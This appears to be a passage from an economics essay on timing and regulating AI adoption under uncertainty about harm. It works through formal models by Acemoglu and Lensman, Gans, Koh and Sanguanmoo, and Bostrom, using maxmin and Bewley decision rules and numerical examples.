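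Let Q_O and Q_N be a sector's output with the old and new technologies, g_O and g_N their growth rates, ρ the discount rate and η the chance that the sector can't switch back. If a disaster would cause yearly damage of δ times the new technology's output, the sector should switch once

Q_N − Q_O > μλη[Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N / (ρ − g_N)].

The left side is this year's gain. The right side is the expected loss from being stuck with a harmful technology.

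In their numerical example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20 per cent, and the damage ranges from one to five times output. When the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year and the old one by 2 per cent, the economy takes about 40 years to switch completely. When the new one grows by 3.8 per cent, the switch takes almost 60 years. Faster growth slows adoption because the damage would grow with the technology's power, while a short delay gives up little compared with the benefits that follow.

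Acemoglu and Lensman don't include ambiguity, but we can use their formula to calculate its effect. With the slower growth rate, the first sector switches after 18 years and the last after 43. If the planner thought the initial chance of a disaster could be anywhere from 10 to 30 per cent, the maxmin rule would always use the worst case, 30 per cent, and the switches would come after 23 and 51 years.

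Gans challenges the assumption that society can learn by waiting. In his model, harms come to light only when people use AI, and wider use makes it more likely that they do. Suppose the planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit b in each period, minus damage d if AI is harmful. If the planner can reverse the adoption, full use in the first period is worth

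b − μd + β(1 − μ)b,

where μ is the chance of harm and β is the discount factor. The last term is the later benefit, which the planner collects only if AI turns out to be safe. Adoption is worthwhile if μ is below

(1 + β)b / (d + βb).

(Gans's manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, but the plus sign follows from his own expression for the value of adoption.)

In the release example, b = 100 and d = 1,000. With β = 0.9, the planner should adopt AI at once if the chance of harm is below 17 per cent. Without learning, the limit would be 10 per cent. Between these limits, the planner accepts an expected loss in the first period to find out whether AI is safe.

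If adoption is irreversible, the planner has a reason to hold back, because any part of the economy that adopts a harmful AI is stuck with it. Full adoption is then best only if the chance of harm is below 5.5 per cent. At 9 per cent, the planner would start by adopting AI in 57 per cent of the economy. So if the chance of harm could be anywhere from 1 to 9 per cent, a maxmin planner would adopt AI fully if adoption were reversible, but only partly if it weren't.

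The better assumption depends on the harm. A laboratory test could show that a system helps people make weapons, so Acemoglu and Lensman's model suits that danger better. The effects of AI on jobs or schools are hard to see before people use it widely, so a limited release that the company can withdraw may reveal more about them than further delay.

### Regulating a developer who knows more

A regulator may also be unsure what a developer will discover. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, apply a worst-case rule to this problem. The developer and the regulator start with the same precise probability that a technology is harmful. As the developer builds more powerful versions, it learns privately and decides when to stop. The ambiguity is about this future learning. The regulator doesn't know how or how fast the developer will learn, so it looks for the policy that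 does best under the least favourable learning process.

The best policy is a fixed fee and a hard limit on development. Below the limit, further development carries no extra tax, so the developer will stop if it receives bad enough news. The regulator is more cautious, so it wants to stop in those cases too. The limit protects against a developer that grows slightly more optimistic because nothing has gone wrong yet. Such a developer would continue under a gradually rising tax, even when the regulator, with the same information, would stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the resulting losses can be unlimited.

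For example, suppose developing a technology to level l yields a gain of l if the technology is safe. There is a 10 per cent chance that it is harmful, in which case the developer loses e^l and society loses twice as much. Without further information, the developer would stop at 2.20 and the regulator would prefer 1.50. The best limit is 1.79 if the regulator values revenue from the fee as highly as society's other gains, and it moves towards 1.50 as the regulator values revenue less. If the regulator also learns about the harm, it should move the limit as its own beliefs change. A developer's growing confidence isn't a reason to raise the limit, so regulators need their own expertise.

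*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies people who hold different beliefs about the risk. A tax designed to make developers pay for the harm they cause doesn't achieve the best outcome, partly because the regulator can't observe what developers expect. The paper proposes that the regulator first choose between immediate release and a restricted trial, and after a trial decide whether to release the system or withdraw it. This resembles the choice in the release example. But the people in the paper each have a precise probability and disagree about what it is, while ambiguity means that a single decision-maker lacks a precise probability.

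### Bostrom's case for short delays

The previous models count the output lost to delay, while Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts the lives lost. He asks when people alive today should want superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) to be launched. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without it, and 1,400 if it arrives safely and keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the only choice were to launch it now or never, launching it would increase their life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97 per cent.

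Waiting can make the launch safer, but people die in the meantime. Let p be the risk of launching today, and let safety research reduce this risk at a continuous rate r. If m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1400 are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, the best delay is

t* = (1/r) ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if this is negative. Suppose research cuts the remaining risk by 10 per cent a year. People should then launch at once if p is below 19 per cent, wait 4.5 years if it is 30 per cent, and wait 9.4 years if it is 50 per cent. Very slow research shortens the best delay, because waiting then achieves little.

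In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest just after a capable system is built, when researchers can study it directly. He therefore tends to favour developing the system quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full use.

Bostrom uses precise probabilities rather than ambiguity. Even when he lets tests reveal the risk, he starts with equal probabilities for seven levels from 1 to 99 per cent. In his simpler model, someone who thought the risk of launching now could be anywhere from 10 to 50 per cent would wait 4.5 years if they used the average and 9.4 years under the maxmin rule. But doubt about how quickly safety research lowers the risk can make the maxmin rule favour a shorter wait. If research might reduce the risk by only 1 per cent a year, then in the worst case any delay achieves almost nothing, and the rule recommends launching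 at once, even though the risk could be 50 per cent.

These short delays also depend on leaving out future generations, whom Bostrom sets aside for later work. He notes that in 2003 he showed very long delays could be best if they reduced existential risk and future people counted. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, a mathematician who also writes about AI risk, calls the paper's support for faster development abhorrent in present circumstances.

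### Worst cases on both sides

The case for delay rests largely on the fact that a catastrophe is permanent, whereas waiting would only postpone many of the benefits of a safe system. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, optimists and pessimists also agreed that rapid progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. And since companies don't bear all the harm they cause, they are likely to move too fast unless someone slows them down. Acemoglu and Lensman reach this conclusion without assuming any ambiguity about the chance of harm, as do Koh and Sanguanmoo.

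Opponents of delay reply that it also causes permanent losses. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that advanced AI might also protect humanity from other dangers. He lists many ways a pause could backfire. It could move development to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so AI would advance abruptly when it ended. A strictly enforced global ban could become permanent, or require a dangerous concentration of power. A pause that came too early could make people unwilling to accept a later one that would do more good.

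Some of these dangers depend on who pauses. A leading company that uses its lead to run more tests can delay only until a competitor catches up, so its pause is unlikely to become permanent. An international ban could last much longer and also stop careless rivals, but it could do more damage if it failed.

When delay and speed could both end in disaster, considering the worst case for only one of them can't justify choosing the other. The maxmin rule compares the worst cases of both, and in the release example it gives a clear answer as long as the probabilities have limits. Without limits, it can't separate the two plans. If the developer thought that its own system and the rival's might each be certain to cause harm, and that the rival might be certain to release first, both plans would have a worst case of −900.

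Bewley's rule, which keeps the status quo unless another option is better under every prior, doesn't settle the question either. With q = 0.1, releasing is worth 90 and waiting is worth 53.5 if p is 0.01, but waiting is better if p is 0.09. A company that hasn't released its system would therefore keep waiting. A government with similar doubts about pausing development would let it continue, because continuing is the status quo.
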